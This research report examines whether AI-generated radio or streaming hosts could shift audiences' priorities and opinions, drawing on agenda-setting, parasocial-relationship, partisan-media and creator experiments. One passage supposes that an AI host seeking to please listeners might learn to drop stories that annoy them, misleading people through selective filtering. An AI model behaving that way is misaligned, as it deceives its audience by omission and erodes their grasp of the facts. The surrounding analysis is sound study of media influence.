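Social media feeds are a harder test because each user sees a different selection. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) describes agenda-setting on these platforms as decentralised, continuous and personalised. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested whether these personalised selections still affect people's priorities. In the summer of 2023 they paid American X users to spend seven weeks on either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, and 4,965 people finished the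 study.

Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On this report's scale, that effect is near the top of the modest range, if it lasts. The estimate is based on about 1,200 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Party loyalty did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities.

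The 4.7 points reflect more than agenda-setting, because the algorithm changed more than the topics. It raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and cut the share from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. Some of the users' opinions also changed. For example, they became 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

Switching the algorithm *off* had no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm had already led people to follow conservative activists, and people usually keep seeing posts from accounts they follow after the algorithm is switched off. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election also found no effect, which many people took as evidence that feeds do not affect politics. The two groups in Gauthier and colleagues' study had chosen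 their original feeds, however, so they may also have differed in ways the study did not measure.

In another experiment that Gauthier and colleagues describe, researchers used a browser extension to re-rank posts on X. Moving hostile partisan posts up or down changed how people felt about the opposing party, so the order of a feed can affect people's attitudes even when the available posts stay the same.

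### One host or many

A single AI host could noticeably change which issues its listeners think important while barely changing national opinion. Suppose 10% of a host's regular listeners call an issue the most important problem, and the host gives them ten extra stories about it. If Geiß's estimate of 2 to 5 points applies to them, that share would rise to between 12% and 15%. If 1% of the country listens, the national figure would rise by at most 0.05 points, which is too small for any opinion poll to detect.

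Talking about the issue all day would not increase the effect in proportion to the added coverage. Geiß's models use the logarithm of exposure, so going from 10 stories to 20 has about as much effect as going from 20 to 40. The inflation result from New Haven also suggests that a host can do little to raise concern about an issue that already worries everybody. A host can probably raise concern most about subjects that its listeners rarely hear about elsewhere.

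A small host could still have a wide effect if larger outlets covered the subjects it raised, as *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* seem to have done with partisan sites in 2015. But a host that only summarises the day's news gives other outlets nothing new to report, unlike the outlets that worked with King and colleagues, which published and promoted their own journalism.

Many hosts could have more influence together if they choose the same topics, and it matters why they do. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026), a simulation of how news outlets in different countries follow one another, tests whether outlets depend on the same news agencies, imitate prestigious papers, or copy each other when a story is new and uncertain. If agencies are the cause, outlets should have similar topics, angles and timing, and should be more alike the more agency copy they use.

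A thousand AI hosts that summarise one agency's reports would probably show this pattern. But their listeners would mostly hear about issues that newspapers and broadcasters were covering anyway, so the hosts would reinforce the existing agenda more than change it.

A shared AI model could do more to change the agenda, because hosts that run on it might favour the same subjects whichever news source they used. Researchers could test this by giving such hosts different news sources and seeing whether they still chose similar topics. Even if they did, hosts with different personas and instructions might raise a subject weeks apart, whereas the packs that King and colleagues organised published on one subject at the same time. An operator who told all the hosts to discuss a subject on the same day would come much closer to the experiment, and could do so without years of negotiation with editors.

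Simulated audiences cannot yet show how large the combined effect would be. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* cites research in which AI agents playing the audience reproduced the direction of human agenda-setting effects but not their size.

How long the effect lasts would depend on whether people keep listening. The posts that King and colleagues prompted stopped within a week, but a daily host can return to a subject before interest fades. The X experiment also suggests that a recommendation can have lasting effects if it introduces people to a source they then choose to follow. A platform that recommends an AI host for a few weeks might therefore influence some listeners' priorities long after the recommendations stop.

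## Whether attachment to a host makes the host more persuasive

People who follow the same host for years often become attached to them. Coughlin's and Hannity's regular audiences probably did, but the studies of their broadcasts could not separate the effect of that attachment from the effect of what the two men said. Attachment might keep people listening, so that they hear more of the host's opinions. It might also make those opinions more convincing than they would be from a stranger. An AI host could benefit either way, if people can become attached to a host that isn't a person.

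### How audiences become attached

During the Second World War, the American singer and radio star Kate Smith raised more than $39 million in pledges for war bonds in one 18-hour radio marathon. She had no experience of war, bonds or politics. Demetriades, Walter and Cohen (2023), in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*, suggest that her inexperience may have helped, because listeners heard a friend asking for help, whereas a general or a politician might have seemed distant or self-interested.

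A decade later, in a 1956 paper, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl tried to explain such responses. They described the parasocial relationship, a lasting one-sided bond that an audience member feels with a media figure who does not know them, as when a listener misses a presenter during the holidays. They also described parasocial interaction, the feeling of give-and-take with the figure during the programme, as when a listener answers the presenter out loud. The two often go together, but a person can have either without the other.

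Broadcasters encourage these bonds by having newscasters appear day after day and speak into the camera to people at home. Speaking directly to the audience seems to work even for unpleasant characters. In the drama *House of Cards*, the corrupt president Frank Underwood often speaks to the camera, and viewers felt a sense of interaction and complicity with him. Self-disclosure helps too. In an experiment that Demetriades and colleagues describe, tweets about a senator's personal life gave readers a stronger sense of interaction than tweets about policy.

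Social media make the relationship with a host seem more reciprocal, because a follower can post a comment and hope for an answer. Stein, Breves and Anders (2022), in *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers*, point out that most such messages are lost among those of a large audience, so they are more like fan letters than conversation. A live AI host could answer many more people than a human streamer can, and in private conversation it could answer everyone. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) treats this ability to "talk back" as a key difference between AI agents and older media figures, and trials of companion chatbots test how it affects people.

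An AI host could easily do the other things that build attachment. It can broadcast every day and speak directly to its listeners. It has no childhood or marriage to disclose, so its personal stories would be fiction, but audiences also become attached to fictional characters. In the survey *Predictors of parasocial interaction and relationships in live streaming*, the streamer's characteristics predicted attachment better than the viewer's did, which suggests a company could design a persona to encourage attachment.

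### Why attachment might persuade

A listener who cannot check a claim about a new law may accept it because the host has seemed reliable for years. In a meta-analysis of 53 studies of social media influencers, Han and Balabanis found that credibility best explained influencers' effects on attitudes, although parasocial bonds also mattered. Attachment differs somewhat from trust. Demetriades and colleagues note that people can forgive lies and other misdeeds in a parasocial relationship, as they can in a friendship. An AI host with an attached audience might therefore keep its influence after mistakes that would ruin a news site's reputation.

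Attachment may also weaken resistance to a message. People sometimes reject a message because they feel that someone is trying to control them, which psychologists call reactance, and they may think of arguments against it as they listen. A friend seems less controlling than an official, and people have less reason to look for flaws in what a friend tells them. If so, an attached audience would raise fewer of the objections that seemed to protect some viewers in Iyengar's New Haven experiments.

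Stories can also persuade through identification, in which people temporarily take on a character's point of view. Someone who has followed a refugee through six episodes of a drama may think differently about refugees, even if no character argues for a policy.

Listeners may also want to please a figure they like, or at least agree with them. In a 1979 study that Demetriades and colleagues cite, Levy found that people compared their political ideas with what they presumed their favourite newscasters thought, and adjusted their own to match. Since newscasters do not usually announce their views, an AI host might influence people this way without stating any opinion. The wish to please can also change what people do without changing what they think. For example, a listener could have bought a war bond to please Kate Smith without feeling any differently about the war.

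### What surveys can show

Audiences tend to agree with media figures they feel attached to. Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, pooled 120 studies from four decades and found a strong correlation between parasocial relationships and persuasive outcomes. Tukachinsky and Sangalang (2016), in *The Effect of Relational and Interactive Aspects of Parasocial Experiences on Attitudes*, report that a 2013 meta-analysis found a small average effect that was not statistically significant, with results that varied widely between studies. They suspected that the results were unclear because researchers had used one questionnaire to measure both parasocial relationships and parasocial interaction. The 2020 analysis gives that explanation little support, because it found that the two did not differ in their effects on persuasion.

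Demetriades and colleagues describe a survey by Cohen and Holbert, whose statistical model accounted for 82% of the variation in Americans' support for Donald Trump. A parasocial relationship with Trump was the strongest predictor, ahead of party and support for his policies. The 82% figure may be inflated, because one questionnaire item was whether the politician "makes me feel comfortable, as if I am with a friend", and a loyal supporter might agree with that simply to express support.

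The pattern is similar in talk radio, the format closest to many AI hosts. Listeners with a stronger bond to a political talk radio host tune in more often and are more likely to act on the host's advice. But a single survey cannot show whether the bond produced the agreement or the reverse.

Suppose a conservative host has 100 regular listeners, and 50 of them shared the host's views before they first tuned in. Of those 50, 40 become attached to the host, but only 10 of the 50 who disagreed do. A survey would find that 80% of attached listeners share the host's views, compared with 20% of the rest, which is a correlation of 0.6 even though the host has not changed anybody's mind. The strong correlation in the 2020 meta-analysis could have arisen partly in this way.

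Political agreement cannot explain every finding. After the death of Steve Irwin, an Australian television presenter who campaigned for wildlife, people with a stronger bond to Irwin supported conservation more strongly, whatever their political ideology. But people who love animals probably liked Irwin more in the first place, so the bond may not have caused their support.

Following the same people over time helps somewhat in showing whether attachment causes persuasion. In Israel, Tsfati and colleagues found that changes in voters' bonds with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu between two elections predicted changes in their party support. Permanent differences between voters cannot explain this result, but a scandal could, by weakening both the bond and support for the party.

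Parasocial interaction with a media figure can be hostile, as when people shout at a speaker on television. In a survey of more than 400 people, Puspasari and Madison found that those who engaged in more parasocial interaction with Trump had more negative attitudes toward him.

### Experiments that changed the bond

Researchers can't make people feel attached to a presenter, but they can vary who delivers a message. Tukachinsky and Sangalang showed 96 American students a charity advertisement about homeless young people. The speaker was either Chace Crawford, a star of the television drama *Gossip Girl* who was popular with similar students, or an unknown actor of the same age, ethnicity and attractiveness. They also varied how directly the speaker addressed the audience. Some students saw the actor look into the camera and greet them, while others heard a voice-over with a still photograph.

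The students felt a stronger bond with Crawford, but neither the bond nor the sense of interaction had a significant effect on their attitudes to homeless people. Each extra point of attachment on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.13 points more agreement, also on a seven-point scale. That is about 2 points on a 0–100 scale, and with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 5. The results are therefore consistent with the bond having no effect or adding a few points.

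The more students with a weak bond to the actor felt personally addressed, the more they felt pressured and wanted to argue back. Students with a strong bond did not react this way. A new AI host that addresses strangers as old friends could provoke the same resistance.

Tukachinsky and Sangalang based these estimates on how attached the students said they felt rather than on which actor they had seen, so some doubt about cause and effect remains. The same doubt applies to *Promoting healthy foods in the new digital era on Instagram*, which compared a popular fitness influencer with a fictitious one. The popular influencer produced more parasocial interaction, which predicted a rise of 0.747 in purchase intentions on the study's scale. But the popular influencer also had a direct effect of −0.710 on purchase intentions, perhaps because viewers suspected a paid promotion. The two effects sum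 to about 0.04, so the popular influencer had almost no overall advantage.

Exposure to a political figure can also strengthen people's bond with that figure. *More than just a tweet* reports an experiment and two correlational studies on Trump. According to Demetriades and colleagues, people who read Trump's Twitter feed felt a stronger parasocial relationship with him, and this made them like him more if they already shared his views. The effect strengthened existing loyalties without winning over opponents, which is consistent with Klapper's account.

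Studies of entertainment provide better evidence of lasting change. Murrar and Brauer (2018) showed some participants an educational sitcom with relatable Arab and Muslim characters, and others a sitcom with an all-white cast. People who saw the Muslim characters scored lower on measures of prejudice, and the difference persisted four weeks later. In a second experiment, a four-minute music video that portrayed Arabs and Muslims as likeable reduced prejudice, while two established methods, imagining meeting a member of the group and reading an article, had no effect.

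In both experiments, lower prejudice was associated with stronger identification with the group. But Murrar and Brauer randomised only which programme viewers watched, not how strongly they identified with the group, so the shows may also have worked by giving viewers new information or making tolerance seem normal. The results suggest that an AI host might be more persuasive as a likeable recurring character in a story than as a host who argues.

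### Politicians who copy influencers

Campaign strategists have concluded from parasocial research that candidates should film themselves casually and post like influencers. Sui (2026) tested this advice in *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*, first analysing 16,572 Reels, Instagram's short videos, from 200 accounts of candidates for American state legislatures. Candidates often used the informal visual style that predicts likes and comments, but they rarely treated viewers as friends, which is the relational side of influencer style.

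Sui then ran two preregistered experiments, with the plan recorded before the data were collected. Sui used AI-generated video to vary the visual style and the relational script while keeping the candidate's face, voice and message the same. Neither the informal look nor the relational script made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent. One candidate Sui interviewed had reached a similar conclusion, that likes are not the same as votes.

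The style imitated the outward signs of friendship but did not create closeness, so the experiments cannot show whether closeness would have increased support. In the earlier experiment with a senator's tweets, personal content increased a sense of interaction, but a brief feeling of contact may be easier to produce than closeness.

Informal video can help politicians. Net Influencer's *TikTok edits influence voter perceptions of politicians, study finds* describes an experiment by Kevin Munger and Valerie Li on "edits", the stylised videos that users make from clips of politicians. The edits made politicians seem more physically attractive and in some cases improved viewers' overall opinion of them. Because other people make the edits, politicians may benefit without appearing to try too hard.

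Informality probably hurts entertainers less than it hurts candidates. Voters infer a candidate's competence for office from clothes, voice and manner. A streamer's followers aren't choosing someone for office, so a messy kitchen can make the streamer seem sincere. Entertainers can also spend years building a bond before they mention politics, and Sui cites evidence that influencers can change political attitudes.

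The effect of a chatty manner could depend on what an AI host does. A host that reads the news or gives financial advice needs to seem competent, so chattiness might reduce its authority. Hosts that sing and play games, such as Neuro-sama, have much less authority to lose, and their audiences may not expect persuasion at all.

### Attachment to artificial figures

Virtual influencers are computer-generated characters with their own social media accounts. Programmers or media agencies create them, and a person often writes the posts, so many are not AI hosts. They still show how audiences respond to a public figure who is not a real person.

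Looi, Chu and Liu (2025), in *Integrating Frameworks in Human-Computer Interaction*, pooled 75 experiments with 27,711 participants and found that virtual influencers were generally less persuasive than human ones, particularly in changing perceptions and attitudes. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers* (2025) also found human influencers more effective. Chu, Looi and Liu (2026), in *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Human Influencers and Virtual Influencers*, analysed 46 experiments and found that people had less favourable attitudes to virtual influencers and their messages, but that the two kinds of influencer had about the same effect on intentions and behaviour. The same three researchers carried out the 2025 and 2026 comparisons, which probably share many experiments, so their agreement on attitudes is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses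 would be.

Virtual influencers were less persuasive than human ones when they had few followers or when participants did not see a follower count, but the gap was negligible when they had many followers. A new AI host might start at a disadvantage that shrinks as its audience grows. However, showing strangers a large follower count tests whether popularity impresses them, not whether years of listening would make them attached.

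Stein and colleagues randomly assigned 179 people, mostly students, to watch a three-minute recording of either a human or a virtual streamer on Twitch. Overall, parasocial interaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants thought the virtual streamer had a less human mind and was less like themselves, which weakened their parasocial response. But when the analysis accounted for those perceptions, the response to the virtual streamer was stronger than the response to the human.

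Novelty might explain part of that hidden advantage, and the novelty would presumably wear off. A three-minute clip also cannot show whether a viewer would still be watching a year later. Most virtual streamers are animated characters performed by humans, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of an artificial appearance than about a host whose words also come from AI.

*How AI Companionship Develops* cites decades of research suggesting that people can form relationships with artificial agents while fully aware that they are not real humans. That awareness does affect how audiences talk about them. *Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan, 2026) compared 69,498 YouTube comments on three virtual influencers and three human ones with similar subjects and subscriber numbers. Commenters mentioned artificial identity in 18.4% of comments on the virtual influencers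 and 0.5% of those on the humans. Comments on the virtual influencers were also more often negative (12.5% against 6.7%), though about two-thirds were positive.

Audiences may dislike being unsure what they are looking at more than they dislike artificiality. MediaCat UK's *Influencer study* describes an experiment, published in July 2026, in which cartoonish virtual influencers performed as well as real people and realistic ones did worse. Chu and colleagues, using a larger body of evidence, found instead that human-like characters made a better impression than anime-like ones and had more effect on what people intended to do. Radio listeners can't see the presenter, and a cloned voice may give them no clue that the presenter is artificial.

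The effect of disclosure probably depends on when it comes. A host that is openly artificial from the beginning attracts people who do not mind, so reminding them should do little damage. If listeners have spent a year believing that the host is human, learning otherwise could destroy the trust their attachment depends on. Studies that put an AI label on a single persuasive message do not measure this loss, because readers have no bond with the message's author.

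### Buying a product and changing a belief

Influencer studies mostly measure whether people like a brand or intend to buy something, which is a poor guide to political influence. Someone with no opinion about face cream may welcome a recommendation, but the same person may have supported one party for decades and have friends who support it too.

Even within marketing, different things drive attitudes and purchases. MediaCat UK reports on a meta-analysis by Pan, Blut and colleagues, who pooled 1,531 effect sizes from 251 papers. Followers' social identity had the strongest effects on their attitudes, while the information and enjoyment a post offered had stronger effects on their intention to buy. By analogy, a host whom listeners see as one of their own might influence their opinions more than their purchases. But people hold opinions about brands much less firmly than political ones.

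Evidence about factual beliefs is thinner. In *Influence You Can Trust?*, Hasell and Chinn (2025) used a nationally representative panel survey to study Americans who trusted influencers for political information around the 2020 election. This trust may have made their beliefs about the election less accurate, but they also tended to know less about politics, which could explain some of their mistakes.

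Fans can reject a favourite figure's political position and still remain fans. Demetriades and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Tukachinsky Forster and Downey, who altered the Twitter feeds of the actors Jack Black, Dwayne Johnson and Ryan Gosling so that they appeared to take liberal or conservative positions on gun control and immigration. Participants who disagreed felt less close to the actor, but existing fans were more likely to separate the actor from the politics. Fans often protected their attachment by deciding that the issue was less important. In Druckman's formula, they kept their evaluation and reduced its weight. An AI host might likewise lead devoted listeners to care less about an issue even if it failed to change their minds about it.

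## Experiments that changed people's media habits for weeks or months

Most experiments on attachment last a few minutes, too short for anyone to become a regular listener. A few researchers have changed what people watched for weeks or months, usually by paying them. This avoided the problem of selective exposure. The researchers could also ask each viewer about many separate beliefs, whereas the studies of Fox News's spread across American towns relied mainly on vote counts.

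### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, report an experiment with 763 regular Fox News viewers. In September 2020, they offered 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week. The other 459 carried on as usual. The paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, or about 25 hours over the month.

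The two researchers chose Fox viewers because Donald Trump was president and they suspected Fox was leaving out bad news about him. If a Democrat had been in office, they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox.

By the end of the month, the paid viewers knew more about the candidates' positions and, as PolitiFact reports, believed less misinformation about Joe Biden. They were 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to think that many other countries had controlled the coronavirus better than the United States, and 13 points less likely to expect Black Lives Matter activists to shoot many more police officers if Biden won. They were also 11 points less likely to say that the president should focus on violent protesters rather than the virus. Their support for voting by mail rose by 7 points, and they viewed Trump and other Republican politicians more negatively.

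Viewers' more basic commitments stayed the same, including their party identification and their attitudes to race, climate change and policing, according to Columbia Journalism Review. They could apparently stop expecting a wave of attacks on the police without changing their minds about policing itself. Similarly, the X experiment shifted some opinions on current events but not party loyalty.

These shifts would have been substantial by the yardstick of 1 and 5 points if they had lasted, but they receded after the payments stopped and most participants went back to their old viewing habits. Forgetting may be one reason, but participants were also hearing Fox's account of events again. Similarly, an AI host might lose much of its influence soon after people stopped listening, especially if they returned to a source that disagreed with it.

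A complete switch from Fox to CNN might have had larger effects. As Truth or Fiction points out, the researchers did not tell the paid group to stop watching Fox, so some may have watched both.

### Partisan coverage filtering

Broockman and Kalla attribute part of the effect to partisan coverage filtering. Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with them, that networks filter coverage by reporting or omitting information depending on whether it helps their side. Audiences then learn a biased set of facts.

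Filtering can happen even when two channels cover the same issues equally. Suppose a government's job scheme cuts unemployment in one city and wastes money in another. One channel spends ten minutes on the first city, its rival spends ten minutes on the second, and neither says anything false. Both audiences will think the scheme is important, so agenda-setting cannot explain why they disagree about it.

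After a month of watching CNN, the paid viewers were less likely to agree that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, presumably because they had seen stories that Fox left out. Even so, most of them did not stay with CNN. Poynter (2022) quotes Broockman as saying that partisan media have power partly because their "consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

The experiment cannot separate the effect of filtering from CNN's other effects on the viewers. CNN also filters its coverage, so the viewers got a second incomplete selection of facts.

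An AI host could easily mislead people by filtering the news, even if nobody intended it to. A host that tries to keep its listeners happy might learn to drop stories that annoy them. Fact-checkers would find nothing wrong with the claims it did make. Listeners are more likely to notice the gaps if they also use other sources, but many partisan viewers don't. In *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption* (2025), Broockman and Kalla found that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Relatively few viewers who share a channel's politics also watch the other side's channels.

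Seeing news from the other side can reduce distrust of it, though not reliably. In *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022), researchers gave people a week of news from an online portal and varied the balance of outlets. Democrats who saw more of the other side's news became less convinced that Fox News was unfair, but Republicans' opinion of MSNBC did not improve in the same way.

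### Five new creators for five months

Most AI hosts would have a single persona, which makes them more like individual social media creators than like CNN, with its many presenters. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied such creators in *How social media creators shape mass politics*. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and encouraged most of them to follow five new creators, chosen by an algorithm to match each person's interests, from August to December 2024.

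Some participants got *mostly political* creators, who covered news and politics from a progressive viewpoint. About 77% of these creators' videos were political. Others got *mostly apolitical* creators, who usually posted about subjects such as food, fashion or celebrities. The Better Internet Initiative, a programme for creators, paid each of them to make about ten videos on climate, democracy, the economy or health. These videos had a liberal message but did not endorse a party. About 20% of the mostly apolitical creators' output was political. A placebo group got *non-political* creators, who were not in the programme.

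Within each of these groups, a third of the participants received only the recommendations. Another third could also earn $1 for each creator they followed. The rest could earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz on the creators' videos. The quiz asked about non-political details so that the questions would not teach politics. Other people received text messages and emails with similar progressive arguments, and a control group received nothing.

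The quizzes had by far the largest effect on viewing. People who took them reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group. They were also about 40 percentage points more likely to answer questions about the creators correctly, compared with a gain of about 5 points without quizzes. Chmel and colleagues therefore based their main results on the quiz groups, each of which had about 360 people at the start. Even in these groups, the assigned political and apolitical creators accounted for only about 6% of the YouTube videos that people watched.

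People learned a lot about politics. Before the election, the control group answered 43% of questions about current political news correctly. The mostly political creators raised that score by 19 percentage points, and the mostly apolitical creators raised it by 10. The effects on opinions were smaller and depended heavily on the comparison group. This table shows the shifts in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean a move in the liberal direction.

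| Outcome | Creators followed | Against the control group | Against non-political creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy views, late October | Mostly apolitical | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Policy views, late October | Mostly political | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Policy views, January | Mostly apolitical | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Policy views, January | Mostly political | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Donations, January | Mostly apolitical | 0.21 | 0.19 |
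| Donations, January | Mostly political | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The October effect on policy views was statistically significant only in comparison with people who followed non-political creators, because that group had moved about 0.1 SD to the right. Chmel and colleagues think the quizzes caused this shift by increasing participants' total use of social media, where the content was more conservative than this young, liberal-leaning sample. That is possible, but the shift was barely significant, and the YouTube histories showed no change in the slant of what people watched. If the shift was partly due to chance, the figures of 0.15 and 0.12 are too high.

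For an AI host, the comparison with non-political creators is better if people listen to its programme instead of other entertainment, while the comparison with the control group is better if the programme adds to the time they spend on media.

In October, compared with non-political creators, the mostly apolitical creators shifted answers on the policy scales by 1.7 to 3.4 points out of 100, depending on the subject, and the mostly political creators shifted them by 1.4 to 1.9 points. These shifts are in the modest range, but they had disappeared by January. Compared with the control group, the October shifts ran from −1.3 to 1.7 points.

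The donation results in January differed from the answers to the attitude questions. Chmel and colleagues asked each participant to divide $100 among charities and campaign groups, and carried out 50 of the choices at random. In the control group, 61% gave to at least one liberal cause. The figure was about 13 points higher among people who followed mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among those who followed mostly political ones. Chmel and colleagues suggest that asking people to make a simple choice between organisations revealed a lasting change that the attitude questions missed. But the choice cost participants nothing. People who followed the non-political creators were also about 6 points more likely than the control group to give to a liberal cause, so progressive videos probably do not explain the whole increase.

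Following the mostly political creators made people several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Neither type of progressive creator had a detectable effect on turnout, protest or other political activity.

### Whether trust made the creators persuasive

The mostly apolitical creators shifted policy views about as much as the mostly political ones, with far fewer political videos. Chmel and colleagues conclude that each of the apolitical creators' political videos was more persuasive, and they think trust is the main reason. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy. Effects also seemed largest among people who felt most connected to the creators they followed.

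This fits the theory of parasocial relationships, but Chmel and colleagues did not assign people to feel connected. People who felt connected may have been more open to the creators' politics from the start. However, the effects seem to have been larger among people whose existing views the progressive videos contradicted, which counts against that explanation.

Diminishing returns could also explain why fewer political videos had as much effect. If the first few videos about the minimum wage have most of the effect, someone who sees five may change their views as much as someone who sees twenty, however much they trust the creator. The sponsored videos also covered the same four subjects as the main policy questions, while the mostly political creators covered the whole campaign.

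The text messages made similar arguments without a personality. They increased agreement with broad progressive ideas about the economy and politics by about as much as the creators did, but their effect on donations was 0.13 SD smaller than that of the mostly apolitical creators. The lack of a personality may explain this difference, but so may the time spent, since watching dozens of videos takes far longer than reading five bullet points every two weeks.

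Entertainers can lose followers when they turn to politics. Chmel and colleagues cite research by Kim and York, who found that people who had regularly commented on Instagram influencers' posts disengaged when those influencers suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began. The creators in the 2024 experiment may have avoided this by discussing politics only occasionally and without taking a party's side. An AI host that became popular by singing and playing games would probably need to be just as careful.

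Some of the people who designed the creators experiment manage the Better Internet Initiative, so they had an interest in the result. But they had no access to the data, and the team registered its main analyses in advance.

### A week of political TikTok

In a shorter experiment, *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2025), students were randomly assigned to watch popular TikTok videos that leaned Democratic, leaned Republican or were not political. After a week, students who had watched either kind of political video reported more sadness, anxiety and anger than those who had watched the non-political videos, which mostly showed animals. The experiment detected no change in their political attitudes.

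Landgrave had expected young adults to be easier to influence because their views are still forming. In an interview for Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine's *TikTok doesn’t change minds—it changes moods* (2026), he said creators rely on emotion because short clips leave little room for argument. The participants were political science students, who may have firmer opinions than other people their age, and they watched the assigned videos on top of their normal TikTok use.

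This result suggests that an AI host could make its audience angry every day without changing their views on policy. It does not rule out persuasion by radio, because a host can explain far more in an hour than anyone can in a ten-second clip.

### Whether repeated exposure adds up

A regular host's influence depends on how much of an effect remains after a given time (persistence) and whether repeated exposures have a larger effect than a single one (accumulation). *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on short pieces of partisan news.

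In one experiment, people watched a Fox News clip against breaking up big technology companies, an MSNBC clip in favour of it, or a recipe for a fried chicken sandwich. Straight afterwards, 64% of the Fox group wanted to break up at least one company, compared with 77% of the recipe group. A week later the figures were 75% and 77%, so the gap had shrunk from 13 points to 2. The MSNBC clip had a more lasting effect. It raised the average number of companies people wanted to break up by 0.49 at first and by 0.23 a week later.

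The other two experiments used articles and also had uneven results. Fox's articles about technology companies had almost no effect after a week, but its article against legalising marijuana still had an effect after two weeks. However, people in the marijuana experiment chose another article to read in the second week, which could have changed or renewed the first article's effect.

Baum and colleagues also tested whether the effects add up by assigning some people partisan articles about marijuana two weeks in a row. They found no sign that two articles did more than one, but the test was too imprecise to settle the question. Each of the nine combinations of articles had at most 148 readers. Two Fox articles could plausibly have had anything from −5 to 5.7 times the effect of one.

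A much larger experiment could give a clearer answer, but few researchers could afford it. One article's effect is small compared with how much people's opinions already differ, so detecting the added effect of a second takes a huge sample. Even if the second article had as much effect as the first, the original design would need 36,439 people, and a version that tested only Fox would need 12,146. If the second article had less effect, which Baum and colleagues think more likely, both designs would need even more people.

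Smaller studies suggest that repeating a message helps a little. Baum and colleagues describe an experiment by Levendusky in which a second partisan editorial had a further effect, but a smaller one than the first. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* compared one message about climate change with three, among 2,588 people whom the researchers followed for up to ten weeks. Repetition made the effect last longer, but only in the short term.

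The creators experiment also suggests that effects grow much more slowly than the number of videos watched. After about ten weeks of videos, policy views had moved by 0.12 to 0.15 SD compared with the placebo group. In the marijuana experiment, reading one Fox article moved opinions by about 0.13 SD. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the article argued about the exact policy in the survey, while the videos covered many subjects. Still, if each video had added the same amount, dozens should have had a far larger effect than one article.

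The Fox viewers heard different news on CNN each day, and their beliefs changed on several subjects at once. An AI host that selects new facts every day could similarly keep changing what its listeners believe about the world, even if it never changes any single opinion very much. Repeating the same argument every morning may soon stop having any further effect.

### What happens when listeners are not paid

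People who choose a host freely may be easier or harder to persuade than people paid to watch. They often agree with the host already, so they have less room to change. Fox viewers paid to watch CNN, for example, had much more to learn from it than a typical CNN viewer does. But people who choose a host may also trust that host more, which is why Chmel and colleagues think their results could understate creators' influence on ordinary followers. Baum and colleagues found signs that effects lasted longer among people who prefer partisan news to entertainment, although those estimates were imprecise.

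Payment also makes participants more attentive. In the creators experiment, people watched the assigned creators on YouTube 9.5 times as much in weeks when a quiz was open, and some were probably watching only to pass it. Ordinary audiences are often less attentive, for example when they have a radio programme on while cooking. The New Haven experiments suggested that inattentive viewers may raise fewer objections, but they will probably also learn fewer facts.

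Payment alone does not keep people watching once the payments stop. Most of the Fox viewers gave up CNN, whereas participants in the creators experiment kept watching their mostly apolitical or mostly political creators after the quizzes ended. The most likely reason is that the algorithm had chosen creators to suit them, while CNN contradicted much of what Fox viewers believed. An AI host that suits its listeners' tastes might keep them without any incentive, but attracting them would be harder, because recommendations without quizzes raised reported viewing by only about 30% as much as the quizzes did.

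To learn how a host influences an audience that already likes it, researchers would need to change what the host says to some followers but not others. Chmel and colleagues explain that this is hard with human creators, because they would have to alter the content they earn their living from, and their followers are difficult to find and survey. The operator of an AI host could do it much more easily by giving randomly chosen listeners a different version of the same programme.

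## Experiments in which AI argues with people

The presenters and creators in these studies were human. Researchers have tested AI persuasion mainly in private text conversations, using chatbots with no programme or following. Those experiments show how far AI can move people by argument alone, and several are large enough to measure this precisely, but they can't show what attachment to an AI host would add.

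### The standard design

Most of these experiments resemble the studies by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Participants rate a statement, discuss it with an AI model instructed to persuade them, and rate it again. But the control group usually chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics instead of reading one-sided information cards. The shift therefore shows how much the AI changes opinions compared with no persuasion.

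*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before talking with an AI, and reports that such warnings help protect people against being persuaded.

### Conversations and static messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design in three experiments with British adults, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and counted 76,977 participants. A summary of the version published in *Science* gives 42,357 people, presumably because many took part more than once.

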